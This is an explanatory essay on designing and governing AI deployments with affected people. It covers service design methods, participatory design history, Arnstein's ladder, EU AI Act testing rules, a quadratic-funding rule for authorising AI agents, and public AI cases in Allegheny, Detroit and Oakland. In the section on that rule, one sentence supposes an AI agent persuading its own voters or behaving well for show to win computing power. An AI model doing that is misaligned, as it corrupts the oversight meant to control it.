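# Designing AI deployments with the people they affect, and what to do when those people cannot be named or gathered

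## What does service design mean by designing with everyone affected?

Service design is the practice of planning the people, steps and materials of a service around those who use it, provide it or are affected by it. The service may be a bank account, a hotel stay or an application for a residence permit. Designers watch how people use the service now, sketch a better version, test it cheaply and change it when it fails. They try to do all this with the people concerned. The practice began in marketing and management in the 1980s, and was later taken up by design consultancies and then by governments. *Service design and participatory design* (Saad-Sulonen, de Götzen and colleagues, 2020) lists laboratories in Denmark, Sweden and France that try out service design tools on public services.

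Service design is relevant to artificial intelligence because organisations now make so many deployment decisions. A deployment decision is a decision about whether, where, for whom and within what limits to use an AI system. For example, a clinic makes one when it lets a chatbot take bookings at night but not discuss symptoms.

Many such systems run on a general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, which a developer builds to serve many uses without fixing them in advance. A clinic, a bank and a schoolchild may all be using the same one. The clinic can at least list its patients, but the developer has no such list of the people its model affects. This makes it harder to involve people in designing the model than in designing the clinic's use of it.

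### From blueprints to principles

Early service design tools had little to do with participation. G. Lynn Shostack, who worked in bank marketing, wanted companies to describe their services as exactly as engineers describe products. In *How to Design a Service*, Shostack (1982) complained that marketers often went ahead with only a written paragraph. Her remedy was the service blueprint, a chart of a service's steps in order. A blueprint for a haircut lists what the barber should do and when. Since no two haircuts come out the same, the company must also decide how much a haircut may differ from the blueprint.

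Shostack took her charting methods from computer systems design, project scheduling and time-and-motion engineering, whose practitioners studied films of workers frame by frame to reduce or eliminate labour. Her scheme includes customers through market research. It treats employees partly as "evidence", her word for the visible signs by which customers judge a service they cannot see or hold. She therefore discusses uniforms and the doubts a patient might have about a physician in cowboy boots.

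By 2011 the field had a textbook, *This Is Service Design Thinking*, by Marc Stickdorn, Jakob Schneider and collaborators. It offers five principles instead of a definition of service design, which Keller (2011) summarises in a review with the same title. Designers should see the service through the customer's eyes (user-centred) and include all stakeholders in the design process (co-creative). They should lay the service out as a sequence of linked actions (sequencing) and give its invisible parts a physical sign (evidencing), as hotel housekeepers do when they fold the end of the toilet paper. They should also consider the whole environment of the service (holistic), although according to the textbook nobody can consider every aspect of it.

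Sequencing and evidencing continue Shostack's concerns, but the "co-creative" principle is new. In co-creative design, stakeholders help make the service through repeated rounds of proposal, trial and revision. Keller thought this fit poorly with the first principle, because if everyone who is part of a service should help shape it, putting the user at the centre may give the user's needs too much weight. She would have preferred the term "people centered". She also thought that letting the business and technology teams comment on finished designs does not count as co-creation.

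*This Is Service Design Doing* (Stickdorn, Hormess and colleagues, 2018), the field's next handbook, came closer to her view. It turned the five principles into six. It replaced "user-centred" with "human-centred" and "evidencing" with "real", split "co-creative" into "collaborative" and "iterative", and kept "sequential" and "holistic". Lawrence, who co-wrote the handbook, restated the list a year later in *What Is Service Design?* (2019), a short guide for the publisher O'Reilly.

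The guide's closing chapter, O'Reilly's *Summary*, says that "human-centred" means designers should "consider the experience of all the people affected by the service", including employees, customers, any other stakeholders and "even noncustomers". The noncustomers who matter here are affected non-users, people whose interests a system touches although they neither use it nor buy it. Under "collaborative", designers should have "stakeholders of various backgrounds and functions" "actively engaged", but noncustomers are not mentioned again. The explanation there is about breaking through an organisation's silos and giving people with different skills a common language, which sounds more like working with colleagues from other departments than with people outside the organisation. The 2011 version of this principle said *all* stakeholders, but the later version omits "all".

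This reading shouldn't be pushed too far, because the principles are rules of thumb for practitioners. They don't forbid designers from inviting noncustomers, and "holistic" does cover the needs of all stakeholders. But designers can address people's needs and experience without ever meeting them. Read literally, the six principles entitle everyone affected to the designer's attention, but entitle only a narrower and more vaguely defined group to take part in the process. The same chapter adds a condition on the organisation's behalf, that the design has to make sense "on the spreadsheet" as well as in the sketchbook.

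### A clinic redesigns its appointments

An invented example shows where that difference matters. A clinic's telephone line jams at eight every morning, when booking opens for that day's appointments, and all of them are taken by half past eight. The manager wants online booking and asks a small team to design it.

The team starts with a stakeholder map. In OECD's *Stakeholder Map*, a recipe for public-service teams, three to five people spend about half an hour filling in three circles: users in the centre, then those who deal with users directly, then those who influence the service from further off. The instructions call for "specific groups, not just 'the public'", so the team lists people with a chronic illness who book every month, parents of small children, and night-shift workers who are asleep at eight, instead of just "patients". Receptionists and nurses go in the next ring, and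 the software supplier and the health authority in the outer one. Hanington and Martin (2021), in *The Pocket Universal Methods of Design, Revised and Expanded*, also include anyone who may be harmed by the project or may sabotage it. That adds a man who has no smartphone, and perhaps the emergency department down the road, which sees the people who failed to get an appointment. An entry can be a role, such as nurses, or one particular person.

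All of this is naming, which means identifying the people or groups affected. *Stakeholder relationship mapping*, a method sheet from the Victorian Government in Australia, gives the purpose of the exercise as to "identify and name stakeholders". The result depends on who draws the map. If nobody on the team has ever booked on behalf of a confused parent, carers may be left off. The OECD recipe does warn against stopping at the usual stakeholders and tells teams to revisit the map as they learn more. This Is Service Design Doing's *Mapping systems* advises designers to draw several maps for different purposes, because a single map with every stakeholder they can think of becomes unreadable. That is sensible advice, and it means someone has to choose whom each map includes.

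The designer next interviews the people on the map, one at a time. These interviews are the start of convening, which means bringing those people into a process where they can be heard. The designer sits beside a receptionist for a morning and talks to patients in the waiting room. To reach patients who gave up on the clinic last year, someone has to go through the records, telephone them and persuade them that an interview is worth an hour of their time.

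The team then draws a journey map, a chart of one person's path through the service from the first symptom to the consulting-room door, showing each contact along the way. The team again has to name whose journey it is, but it doesn't have to convene anyone, since it can draw the map with no patient present. People are most easily left out at this step. For example, a map that begins when the patient opens the booking page leaves out the man without a smartphone.

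A workshop is the hardest activity to gather people for, because receptionists, a nurse, some patients and the manager all have to be in one room at the same time and feel confident enough to disagree with each other. Keller's account of the textbook brings customers, employees and other stakeholders together at this stage, while ideas are still easy to change or drop. If the clinic holds its workshop on a weekday morning, it will get retired patients and miss night-shift workers, even if the map includes them.

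After that the team builds a prototype, which for a service partly means acting it out. Keller doubts that a storyboard can adequately represent something like a visit to a pharmacy, and describes designers working with scripts, props and role-play, with employees playing customers and customers playing employees. At the clinic, a patient plays the receptionist while the receptionist tries to book an appointment on a paper mock-up of the screen. A carer finds that she cannot book for her father without his password. The team then revises the prototype and needs the same people, or others like them, to test it again. Keller counts their inclusion at every earlier stage as one of two keys to getting a new service accepted.

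Designers may also work with personas, which are descriptions of invented individuals who each stand for a group. A clinic might have "Marek, 44, night porter". *Creating personas*, from This Is Service Design Doing, recommends about three to seven core personas because nobody remembers more. A team may add extreme cases for testing, including people who would never use what the organisation offers. Governments also use personas for policy. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) recommends them for understanding people who will use a service or whom a policy will affect.

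Service design used personas to represent absent people long before anyone thought of simulating them with a language model. A persona is a stand-in, meaning a person, body or simulation that takes part on behalf of people who are absent. The handbook warns that staff who rarely meet customers invent idealised ones, and that the resulting personas are useless and can be dangerous because they make wrong assumptions look like real people. The remedy is to check personas against research and against the people themselves, by seeing whether frontline staff can match real customers to the persona and whether the team can find anyone who fits it. This works for Marek because the clinic has night porters on its books. It works less well the harder the absent people are to find.

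### Where participation had force behind it

Participatory design is an older tradition that began with a different concern. In the 1970s, as managers in Scandinavia brought computers onto the shop floor, researchers joined with trade unions to give workers some influence over the change. *Participatory Design that Matters* (Bødker and Kyng, 2018) retells this history to recover the parts that later designers dropped.

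The first of these projects ran from 1971 to 1973 with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union. At one factory, the project showed that a new production-planning system would inevitably lead to more overtime. The system's shop-floor terminals let workers enter data but gave them no information back. New computer-controlled machines could not be programmed on the shop floor, which took flexibility and control away from the people who ran them. These problems concerned hours, information and control rather than confusing screens, and the unions could bargain over them. The early projects also worked on formal agreements between employers and unions about introducing technology. Union representatives sat on the projects' steering committees and shared in their decisions.

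A union solves both parts of the clinic's problem. It can name its members because it keeps a list of them, and it can gather them because it has meetings and elected officers. It can also refuse to cooperate, which a patient in a workshop can do only by leaving.

The Utopia project, which began in 1981, tried to go beyond bargaining over management's systems by building an alternative for newspaper production. Bødker and Sundblad, who both worked on it, write in *Usability and interaction design* that one strong goal was to "give the end users a voice". Graphic workers tried out future tools with low-tech prototypes, well before laser printers were common. The project's methods spread throughout computing, but its product did not, because cooperation with the company that was to build and sell the system broke down. Newspapers went on choosing from much the same commercial systems as before.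 Bødker and Kyng add that the political side of participatory design gradually faded as unions grew weaker, while the workshops and prototypes remained in use. They also report that users now often find participation tiresome, because it takes a lot of effort and has little to do with goals that matter to them.

Service design is one of participatory design's successors. Saad-Sulonen and colleagues argue that it took participatory design's tools into the public sector but left behind the concern for democracy. They also argue that participatory design stayed academic and had trouble growing beyond single projects, while service design gained acceptance, partly because its practitioners could talk to managers in their own language. They propose that the two fields work together. That seems reasonable as far as it goes, though adopting participatory design's sensitivities would not replace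 a union's power to say no.

### Hearing people and letting them decide

The unions had some power over the decision itself, which the clinic's patients lack. This difference is usually described using Arnstein's (1969) *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which examined US federal programmes for urban renewal and against poverty. Arnstein sorted what officials called participation into eight rungs by how much power citizens had. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials set out to educate or cure the participants. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control, in which citizens can negotiate with those in charge, hold most of the decision-making seats, or run the programme themselves.

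Arnstein criticized consultation used alone because it "offers no assurance" that anyone will take citizens' ideas into account. In surveys she cites, poor mothers repeatedly ranked small playgrounds as their top wish, but most of them did not know what else was available. She thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free prepaid health insurance was a possibility. The people who write a questionnaire can therefore influence its results by choosing which options to mention.

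Yet she also tells of Denver, where local shopkeepers overcharged residents, and planners assumed the residents needed lessons in how to shop. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice and cashed welfare cheques. The planners dropped the lessons, and both sides agreed on new credit institutions instead. Consultation did good there because the planners chose to listen, but the residents would have had no remedy if the planners had ignored them.

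Most comparisons need fewer than eight rungs, although Arnstein called her ladder a simplification and said there might be 150 in real life. The most important division is between placation and partnership. Everything below partnership is consultation in a broad sense, because people give their views and the organiser keeps the whole decision. This includes placation, since a hand-picked member of an advisory board can always be overruled. From partnership upwards, the decision is shared, and the organiser either needs the participants' agreement to proceed or must follow what they decide.

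The clinic has consulted people carefully, but it has not given them power over the decision. The OECD recipe has the team mark on its map whom to interview, whom to inform, whom to consult on early ideas, and who needs to approve or support the prototyping. A patient or a receptionist could be marked as an approver, but in most clinics it will be the manager. Service designers are supposed to ask even "whether it should exist", according to O'Reilly's *What Is Service Design?*, so a receptionist at the workshop may well say that the clinic should keep the telephone line and forget the website. The manager can record her objection and still sign the software contract without breaking any of the six principles. The clinic would have needed to set a rule before the first interview to make her objection binding, such as no launch until the receptionists and a panel of patients agree.

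## What must be true for this practice to govern an AI deployment?

The clinic's manager could note a receptionist's objection and sign the software contract anyway. How much that matters depends on whether she is designing a service, which means working out how to offer something well, or governing a deployment, which means deciding whether an AI system may act on people at all, within what limits, and who can stop it. Both require knowing how the system affects people, so service design can inform governance. But they differ in who makes the decision, whether people can refuse, whether their interests conflict, and whether anyone can undo a failed trial.

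### Sponsors, refusals and conflicts

Service designers work for a sponsor and accept that the service has to cover its costs, which is why O'Reilly's guide calls for it to make sense on the spreadsheet. This is a reasonable limit for a hotel, because unhappy guests eventually reduce its revenue. It works less well when the service harms people who pay the sponsor nothing. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to pick out claims for checking. The office's spreadsheet shows the staff hours saved, but not the month a claimant spends without money while an official investigates a false alarm.

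Inviting claimants to a workshop doesn't by itself change who decides. For *Beyond Good Intentions* (2021), Goodwill, Bendor and van der Bijl-Brouwer interviewed seven service designers about power in public and social projects. They recruited the designers from their own networks and acknowledge that the sample cannot represent the profession. But earlier work they review also suggests that co-design often fails to shift power in everyday practice, despite its promise to do so. They also cite Bratteteig and Wagner, who analyzed four IT projects and concluded that taking part in some decisions matters more than in others. For example, claimants might rewrite the letter that tells them about a check but have no say over the rule that selects them for one.

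Customers who dislike a service can usually go elsewhere, and losing enough of them gives a sponsor a reason to listen. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a paper on how people challenge algorithmic decisions, points out that people have few alternatives when organisations use algorithms to decide on jobs, credit or housing. A job applicant, for example, can't avoid every employer that screens CVs with AI.

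Baumer and Silberman, in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, offer questions for judging when a technology is the wrong answer. A designer who asks them can advise the sponsor to drop the project, but the sponsor can ignore the advice. The question of whether to build also has to come early. *The urban right to AI* (2026) observes that people tend to find participation tokenistic when it begins after the organisers have fixed the objectives and datasets, and concludes that cities should build it into commissioning and procurement. Even an early refusal may go unrecorded, because Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that public agencies record participation in categories such as attendance and coded feedback, and that demands not to deploy a system are lost because they fit none of these categories.

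Workshops are most useful when people disagree because someone lacks information, as Arnstein's Denver planners did until residents corrected them. Other disagreements remain even when everyone is fully informed. For example, faster automated decisions help claimants with simple cases and save taxpayers money, but hurt those whom the system wrongly refuses, and no prototype will make all of these people want the same thing.

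One group also cannot safely speak for another. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about AI in welfare decisions. Benefit recipients were more sceptical than non-recipients, who overestimated how much recipients trusted AI even when the researchers rewarded them for a realistic estimate. A panel with few recipients would therefore probably lean towards approval, and its members might believe that recipients agreed with them.

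Participatory design once assumed that such conflicts would arise. Goodwill and colleagues relay the criticism that designers later assumed working with users would almost inevitably lead them to do the right thing. That assumption gives an organisation no way to settle a conflict.

### Trials on real people

Service designers expect to fail and learn from it. O'Reilly's guide recommends starting with small, cheap experiments and "allowing them to fail". When the carer at the clinic couldn't book for her father on a paper mock-up, she lost a few minutes, but failures in a live system affect patients.

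Iteration suits only harms that can be reversed. A clinic can correct a double booking the same day. A bank can refund a wrongly charged fee, but it can't give back the time the customer spent complaining. If a screening system wrongly rejects a job applicant and the employer hires somebody else, repairing the software doesn't give her the job. Iteration also works less well when harms are slow to appear. A team that revises its system every two weeks will revise it about 25 times before noticing a harm that takes a year to appear. By then the organisation may have dismissed the staff who knew how to run the old procedure.

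European Union law sets this limit on some trials. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 60*, a company may test certain high-risk AI systems in real conditions before they go on the market, but only under a plan that a national authority has approved. In most cases, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. A test may last six months and be extended by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The company may run the test only if the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions can be "effectively reversed and disregarded". The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141*, part of the law's preamble, gives the possible consequences of testing for individuals as the reason for these safeguards. In law enforcement, a company may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible,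 but then neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people in it.

These protections are strong for the people inside the trial, but they don't cover everyone the trial affects. A company testing an exam-marking system needs consent from the pupils whose papers the system marks, but not from the pupils competing with them for university places. A participant who withdraws cannot undo what the company has already done. Article 60 covers only tests before a system reaches the market, while an iterative team keeps changing its service afterwards.

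### Conditions for governing with the people affected

If service design is to govern a deployment, and not only improve one, five things have to be true:

- The organiser can identify the people the system affects.
- Those people know that it affects them.
- The organiser can reach them, and they can afford to take part.
- They can judge the proposal.
- The organiser is able to change course, and has to do so when the process goes against it.

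Identifying people is the naming step from the clinic's stakeholder map. The clinic does this fairly well because it keeps patient records. But a newcomer who gave up on the online registration form is also affected, and she isn't in the records.

People who don't know that a system affects them have no reason to answer an invitation. In a survey by the British research institute NatCen, 93% of UK adults had heard of driverless cars, but only 24% had heard of AI being used in decisions about loan eligibility, and 18% in welfare assessments. Even people who know AI is used in welfare assessments may not know whether it assessed their own claim. Public lists of AI systems help only partly. According to a study cited in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), the Canadian government's AI register lets people see a system but not challenge it.

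Reaching people costs money, and without pay, only those who can spare the time will come. *The urban right to AI* notes that many participatory projects depend on training, facilitation, translation and continuing pay, and argues that cities should budget for these instead of relying on volunteers.

People need more than an explanation of a proposal to judge it. *Beyond Explanation* separates why a system made a decision from whether the decision was correct. An organisation that explains its system chooses what to disclose, but someone who contests a decision needs to direct the inquiry herself. Some organisers avoid this difficulty by inviting people who already know the subject. *PolicyPad* (2025), for example, describes a tool for drafting rules on how language models should behave, which its developers tried out in eight sessions with 22 experts in mental health and law. Such experts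 can spot a bad rule about legal advice, but they are not the tenants who will rely on that advice. Training also cannot enable anyone to weigh a risk that nobody has noticed yet.

An organiser may want to change course but lack the power to do so. If the clinic rents its chatbot from a supplier that in turn rents the underlying model from a developer, the manager can narrow the chatbot's tasks or switch it off, but she can't retrain the model. An organiser may also be unwilling to change course. *Participatory AI* (2025), which applies the Scandinavian tradition to AI, argues that it is unrealistic to expect systemic change from technology companies that adopt participation voluntarily, and calls for legal and institutional conditions. *Between Niti and Nyaya* puts most participatory AI projects on the informing and consulting rungs of Arnstein's ladder. Pandey and Saxena found no case in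 the literature they reviewed where co-design had made a public AI system genuinely accountable without outside legal authority.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) offers one way to check whether an organiser changed course. It treats participation as documented influence that someone can link to a change in an AI system or in the limits on it, so a list of attendees would not be enough. This check works only after the event, and an organiser could still pass it by responding to ten suggestions about wording while ignoring the one objection that would have cost money.

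Consultation can do good without all five conditions. What separates governing from consulting is the obligation in the last one.

### A rule for counting supporters and objectors

An organiser who meets all five conditions still needs a way to turn conflicting views into a decision. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes one based on mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for groups whose members have private and partly conflicting interests. The proposed rule determines, for each period, whether an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) may run and how much computing power it gets. The paper contains definitions and proofs but no trial with actual participants.

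Each participant is a verified person with a balance in a currency created for this purpose. People who expect to benefit from the agent contribute on the supporting side, and people who expect harm contribute on the objecting side. The two sides stay separate until the end of the period. Then the rule takes the square root of every contribution, adds up the roots on each side, and squares each total. For a side with m contributions, from c₁ to cₘ, the count is

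S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₘ)²

The formula comes from quadratic funding, a method for financing public goods that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed in 2019. It gives weight to the number of contributors as well as the size of their contributions. In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters contribute 4 each. The square root of each contribution is 2, and the roots add up to 10, which is squared to give the supporters a total of 100. A single objector contributes 36, which has a root of 6, so the opposing total is 36. The agent may run because 100 is more than 36, even though the supporters contributed only 20 between them.

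The supporters need a minimum count, called the participation floor, as well as a lead. An idle agent may start only if the lead is at least as large as a set start margin. A running agent may continue while its lead stays at or above a halt margin, which is no higher than the start margin. A gap between the margins keeps the agent from switching on and off with every small shift in opinion.

A safety limit set by outside evaluation overrides both sides, and no contribution can raise it. An agent outside the limit doesn't run, however many people support it, and an agent inside it never receives more computing power than the certified maximum. Chandra and colleagues would enforce the result through hardware. The governing body issues a signed licence with a computing budget and an expiry date, and the chip stops when either runs out. The deployer also posts a bond, which it forfeits to harmed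 objectors if a later inquiry confirms the harm.

Chandra and colleagues present their example as a case where broad support beats concentrated wealth. But in their main theorem, people are willing to contribute up to roughly what the outcome is worth to them, so the 36 may measure how much the objector stands to lose, not how rich he is. If so, the rule would let five people gain 4 each while one person loses 36. The safety limit would prevent this only if the evaluators counted his loss as a safety failure. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that willingness to contribute is not the same as welfare, and that the formula only partly corrects for wealth.

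They also specify which agents the rule suits. The agent should have a bounded, identifiable community of stakeholders with the standing to authorise it. Its effects should be significant but reversible, and its activity should grow with computing power, because that is what the rule controls. There should be real disagreement among stakeholders about the agent, the decision should recur, and someone should be able to establish afterwards what happened.

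On these criteria, Chandra and colleagues rate several kinds of agents as strong fits: those that allocate resources for a city or power grid, manage an online collective's treasury, run a shared laboratory or scientific computing facility, or maintain open-source software. They rate public-service delivery and community content moderation as medium fits. Moderation has a legitimate electorate, but nobody can settle definitively whether a given decision did harm.

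General-purpose consumer chatbots are a poor fit because they have no bounded community, their worst outcomes could be catastrophic, and the harm they do doesn't depend on how much computing they use. Personal assistants are also a poor fit, since each serves one person and there is no group to make decisions. Chandra and colleagues also rule out weapons and adversarial trading agents, and they consider the rule unsuitable wherever harm is diffuse, delayed or contested.

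The rule takes most of the five conditions as given. Someone has to decide who counts as a stakeholder before the counting starts, and Chandra and colleagues leave that decision outside their model. They also assume that the organiser can tell real people from false identities. If the objector in their example could split his 36 among 36 invented people, his objection would count as 1,296 instead of 36. The agent may also influence its own voters, by persuading them directly or behaving well for show, and then receive computing power because of opinions it shaped. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem and have not yet solved it.

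Getting a deployer to accept the rule is also difficult. Companies are unlikely to adopt it as a product feature, but a regulator might require it, or the members of a cooperative might want it for an agent they own together. To make the rule attractive, the proposal would cap the deployer's liability at the bond as long as the agent stays within its authorised limits. This cap benefits the deployer only where the law would otherwise make it pay more.

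### What missing objectors do to the count

The following calculation is the author's own, not Chandra and colleagues', and uses invented numbers. It applies their formula to a group that the organiser has only partly enrolled. It assumes that the agent is within the safety limit and that the supporters have reached the participation floor, and it leaves out the start and halt margins.

If n objectors contribute c each, the sum of their roots is n√c, so their side counts n²c. If only a share p of them enrols, the sum shrinks to pn√c and the side counts p²n²c. The share enters as a square, so losing half the objectors removes three quarters of their count. Take 100 objectors and 60 supporters who would each contribute 1:

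| Objectors enrolled | Objecting side counts | Supporting side counts | Does the agent run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 3,600 | No |
| 75 | 5,625 | 3,600 | No |
| 50 | 2,500 | 3,600 | Yes |
| 10 | 100 | 3,600 | Yes |

The result reverses between the rows of this table because the organiser failed to enrol half of the people who would have objected, not because anyone changed their mind.

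A simple head count would also have reversed, at 50 against 60, so the square-root rule did not cause the reversal in this case. The rule matters when contributions differ in size. Suppose one company that contributes 3,600 replaces the 60 supporters. If contributions were simply added, the company would win by 3,600 to 100, but under the square-root rule it loses by 3,600 to 10,000. Chandra and colleagues wanted this protection against concentrated wealth, and it is valuable to people who each have a little to lose. But it depends on turnout. At least 61 of the 100 objectors must contribute to outweigh the company, so they would lose with 50.

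Supporters may be missing as well, but probably a smaller share of them than of objectors. If the shares were equal, the result would stand. Many supporters will be users of the agent, who have accounts and can see what it does for them, and the operator can message them all. An affected non-user has no account and may never have heard of the agent. Chandra and colleagues warn that thin or unrepresentative participation weakens the guarantees of their rule, but the participation floor applies only to the supporting side. The agent therefore stays off if few supporters turn up, but is more likely to run if few objectors do. The missing objectors also lose their claim to compensation, because the deployer's bond goes only to harmed people who contributed on the objecting side.

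Even people whom the organiser has named and invited may sensibly stay away. Taking part means registering, reading the proposal and working out what it would do. Chandra and colleagues' formula for what a participant gains omits this effort. Suppose each objector would lose L if the agent ran, and the effort of taking part is equivalent to a loss of k. Leaving aside any payment for taking part, the most an objector can gain is L, and only if her own contribution changes the result. If k is larger than L, every objector does better to stay away. The process then counts no objectors, however many there are.

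Suppose an agent wastes €2 worth of time for each of a million people, and taking part would cost each of them €5. The total loss is €2 million, but the recorded opposition is zero. Even people whose loss exceeds the cost may still not take part, because stopping the agent would benefit everyone who opposes it, and each can hope that others will act. Anyone who takes part and loses ends up worse off than if they had done nothing, because the rule spends both sides' contributions on running and overseeing the agent.

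The formula is more likely to work when the contributors are few and know who they are. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes it for a different purpose, to match what AI developers spend on safety research. Under the paper's liability scheme, only the developers have to coordinate, "instead of countless potential victims".

An organiser could pay the million objectors to take part. Chandra and colleagues' model already includes a bonus for early contributors, paid if the agent doesn't run. But no single objector is likely to change the result, so each payment would have to cover almost the whole €5. The organiser would spend nearly €5 million to register a loss of €2 million.

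## What happened when the people affected by a public AI system could be named?

Public agencies can usually identify the people their AI systems affect. A child-welfare office that scores families already has a file on each of them, and a welfare office has the address of everyone who applies. Because these people are easy to identify and most live near enough to attend a meeting, designing systems with them should work better here than almost anywhere else. But in the best-documented cases, agencies mostly asked people for their views and then made the decisions themselves. When a system did end after people objected to it, elected politicians ended it.

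### What participation meant in 80 AI projects

For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues searched computing conference papers for projects that had used participatory methods to design an AI system. They found 80, including predictive models, recommenders and robots, and interviewed 12 people who had worked on them. Their counts describe the field in 2023, not current practice, but later critics still build on them.

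They distinguished four modes of participation. An organiser consults people by collecting their preferences, for example by having them rank policies. The organiser includes people when they discuss options somebody else drew up, and collaborates with them when they help create the options. People own a project when they shape how the process runs and decide its outcome, as at the top of Arnstein's ladder. Only ownership guarantees a share in the decision, because an organiser can collaborate with people on a design and then reject it.

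Most of the projects only consulted:

| What happened | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants could influence the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| Participants gave preferences or values, for example in surveys or role-play | 68 |
| The team met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Participants could influence the model itself, such as its inputs or thresholds | 8 |
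| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Community members took part from beginning to end | 3 |
| Participants could rule out AI | 0 |

The zero partly reflects how the reviewers chose the papers. As Delgado and colleagues point out, these were AI projects from the start. A community that persuaded its city not to buy an algorithm would probably not appear in a paper about designing one. We therefore can't use the review to estimate how often people refuse AI, but it does suggest that refusal is not an option once a design project has begun.

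The interviewees knew they were falling short. They blamed deadlines, funding and managers' targets, and one admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Another had started with the people easiest to contact and left out those the project was supposed to benefit.

### Who spoke for the families in Allegheny County

Pandey and Saxena tried to explain why this gap persists. Their argument that agencies' records lose demands not to deploy a system comes from 22 documents on three public systems in the United States: eight on child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seven on facial recognition in Detroit and seven on police surveillance in Oakland. The documents include contracts, evaluations, ordinances and minutes. Both authors coded all of them and settled their disagreements by discussion. They used five categories:

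- Voice representation: whether a document quotes community members, paraphrases them, reduces them to a statistic or leaves them out.
- Input language: what the document calls their contribution, such as "feedback", "concerns" or "opposition".
- Decision language: how the agency justifies its decision, for example as "evidence-based".
- Structural position: where community views appear, which could be in an appendix or as a condition for going ahead.
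- Absence markers: what people said elsewhere that the document omits.

Since August 2016, Allegheny County has used a screening tool that gives a family a risk score when someone calls the child-welfare hotline to report suspected maltreatment. In its published answers to common questions, the county calls community engagement "a priority" and mentions six project-specific meetings, but the answers don't include what anyone said at them.

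A separate evaluation lists the outside stakeholders in the process as caseworkers, supervisors, agency leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the 22 documents shows a family taking part. The county could identify the families, because the tool runs on data it already holds about them. It never convened them, and professionals stood in for them.

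These professionals did have some influence once the tool was running. In a 2022 study cited by Pandey and Saxena, Cheng and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate at which the county took up reports. Workers, who could depart from the score, reduced the disparity to 9%. But correcting individual scores did not address a more basic objection. In earlier research by Brown and colleagues, affected families objected to treating poverty as a sign of maltreatment. No official document shows that the county considered this objection, even to reject it. The county's ethical reviewers concentrated on accuracy and found it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate tool.

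### Detroit's vote and Oakland's commission

Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. By 2020, a coalition of civil rights groups had opposed it at several council hearings. Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told the council that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate answered on behalf of crime victims, who he thought would want every available tool, and the council extended the contract.

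The campaign won an ordinance in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. But it has an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define themselves and the council handles in closed session. Petty, who by then described herself as "beyond exhausted", predicted that repeated extensions would undermine the rule.

After residents campaigned against a surveillance centre at Oakland's port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Under a later ordinance, the police can't acquire surveillance technology until the commission has reviewed it and the city council has approved it. To approve it, the council must find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs.

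Pandey and Saxena call this a partial escape and attribute it to four conditions. The law contained a way to refuse before any particular consultation began. The reviewing body was independent of the police, who had to justify the technology and report on it every year. Even so, the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff. In 2021 the group Secure Justice sued, alleging that the police and the city attorney had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested.

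Pandey and Saxena call the first condition a "binding no", a term that overstates the commission's power. The ordinance requires the council to consider the commission's recommendation but not to follow it, so only the council can refuse. In December 2025, the council voted 7–1 to continue with a network of nearly 300 vehicle-tracking cameras from the company Flock, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What’s with Oakland’s Flock contract?* (2026). Eight months later, the city still hadn't signed the $2.25 million contract. The commission's role is still consultative, though it has a guaranteed hearing, which the families in Allegheny never had.

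### Do records filter out demands to stop?

Pandey and Saxena call their proposed mechanism the legibility trap. They borrow from the political scientist James Scott, who described how states simplify society into categories that officials can administer. An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it usually chooses its categories before the first meeting. If its form has spaces only for attendance, data security and accuracy, the agency can record one resident's request for stronger passwords but not another's objection to having the system at all. More skilful facilitation won't help the second resident, because the form has already been designed.

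Allegheny fits this explanation best, but the evidence is incomplete. Pandey and Saxena meant to include one community document for each case, yet all eight on their Allegheny list are official or commissioned. The families' objection comes from outside research, so the documents don't establish that anyone raised it at a county meeting and an official left it out. The families may never have been invited. That would also be a serious failure, but a better form wouldn't fix it.

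Detroit fits less well, because everybody knew that the opponents wanted the contract to end, and the council voted on exactly that question. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a statement about racial injustice as one preference among others and then decided that the others outweighed it. That may be a fair criticism of the debate, but their main document for the meeting is a WDET radio report, which can't show everything the councillors said or considered. The opponents' demand also wasn't lost in the paperwork, since the council heard it and overruled it.

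The conclusion is also limited because Pandey and Saxena selected each case to show a different form of the trap, so finding it in all three is little evidence of how common it is. They found no case of co-design that worked without outside legal authority, and they accept that a single one would prove them wrong. Such a case would test whether participation needs legal backing, but not whether records filter out refusals. Testing that would require comparing recordings of meetings with the official minutes and counting the demands that were left out.

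Demands to stop a system sometimes succeed. In November 2026 San Diego's council voted 7–0 to end the city's use of Flock's licence-plate readers, five months after a majority had voted to continue. The vote is reported in *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a story by the broadcaster KPBS that the community group PANA republished. Members of the public addressed the council, according to McWhinney's *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams* (2026). The city had earlier dropped a streetlight-camera programme after public opposition, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026).

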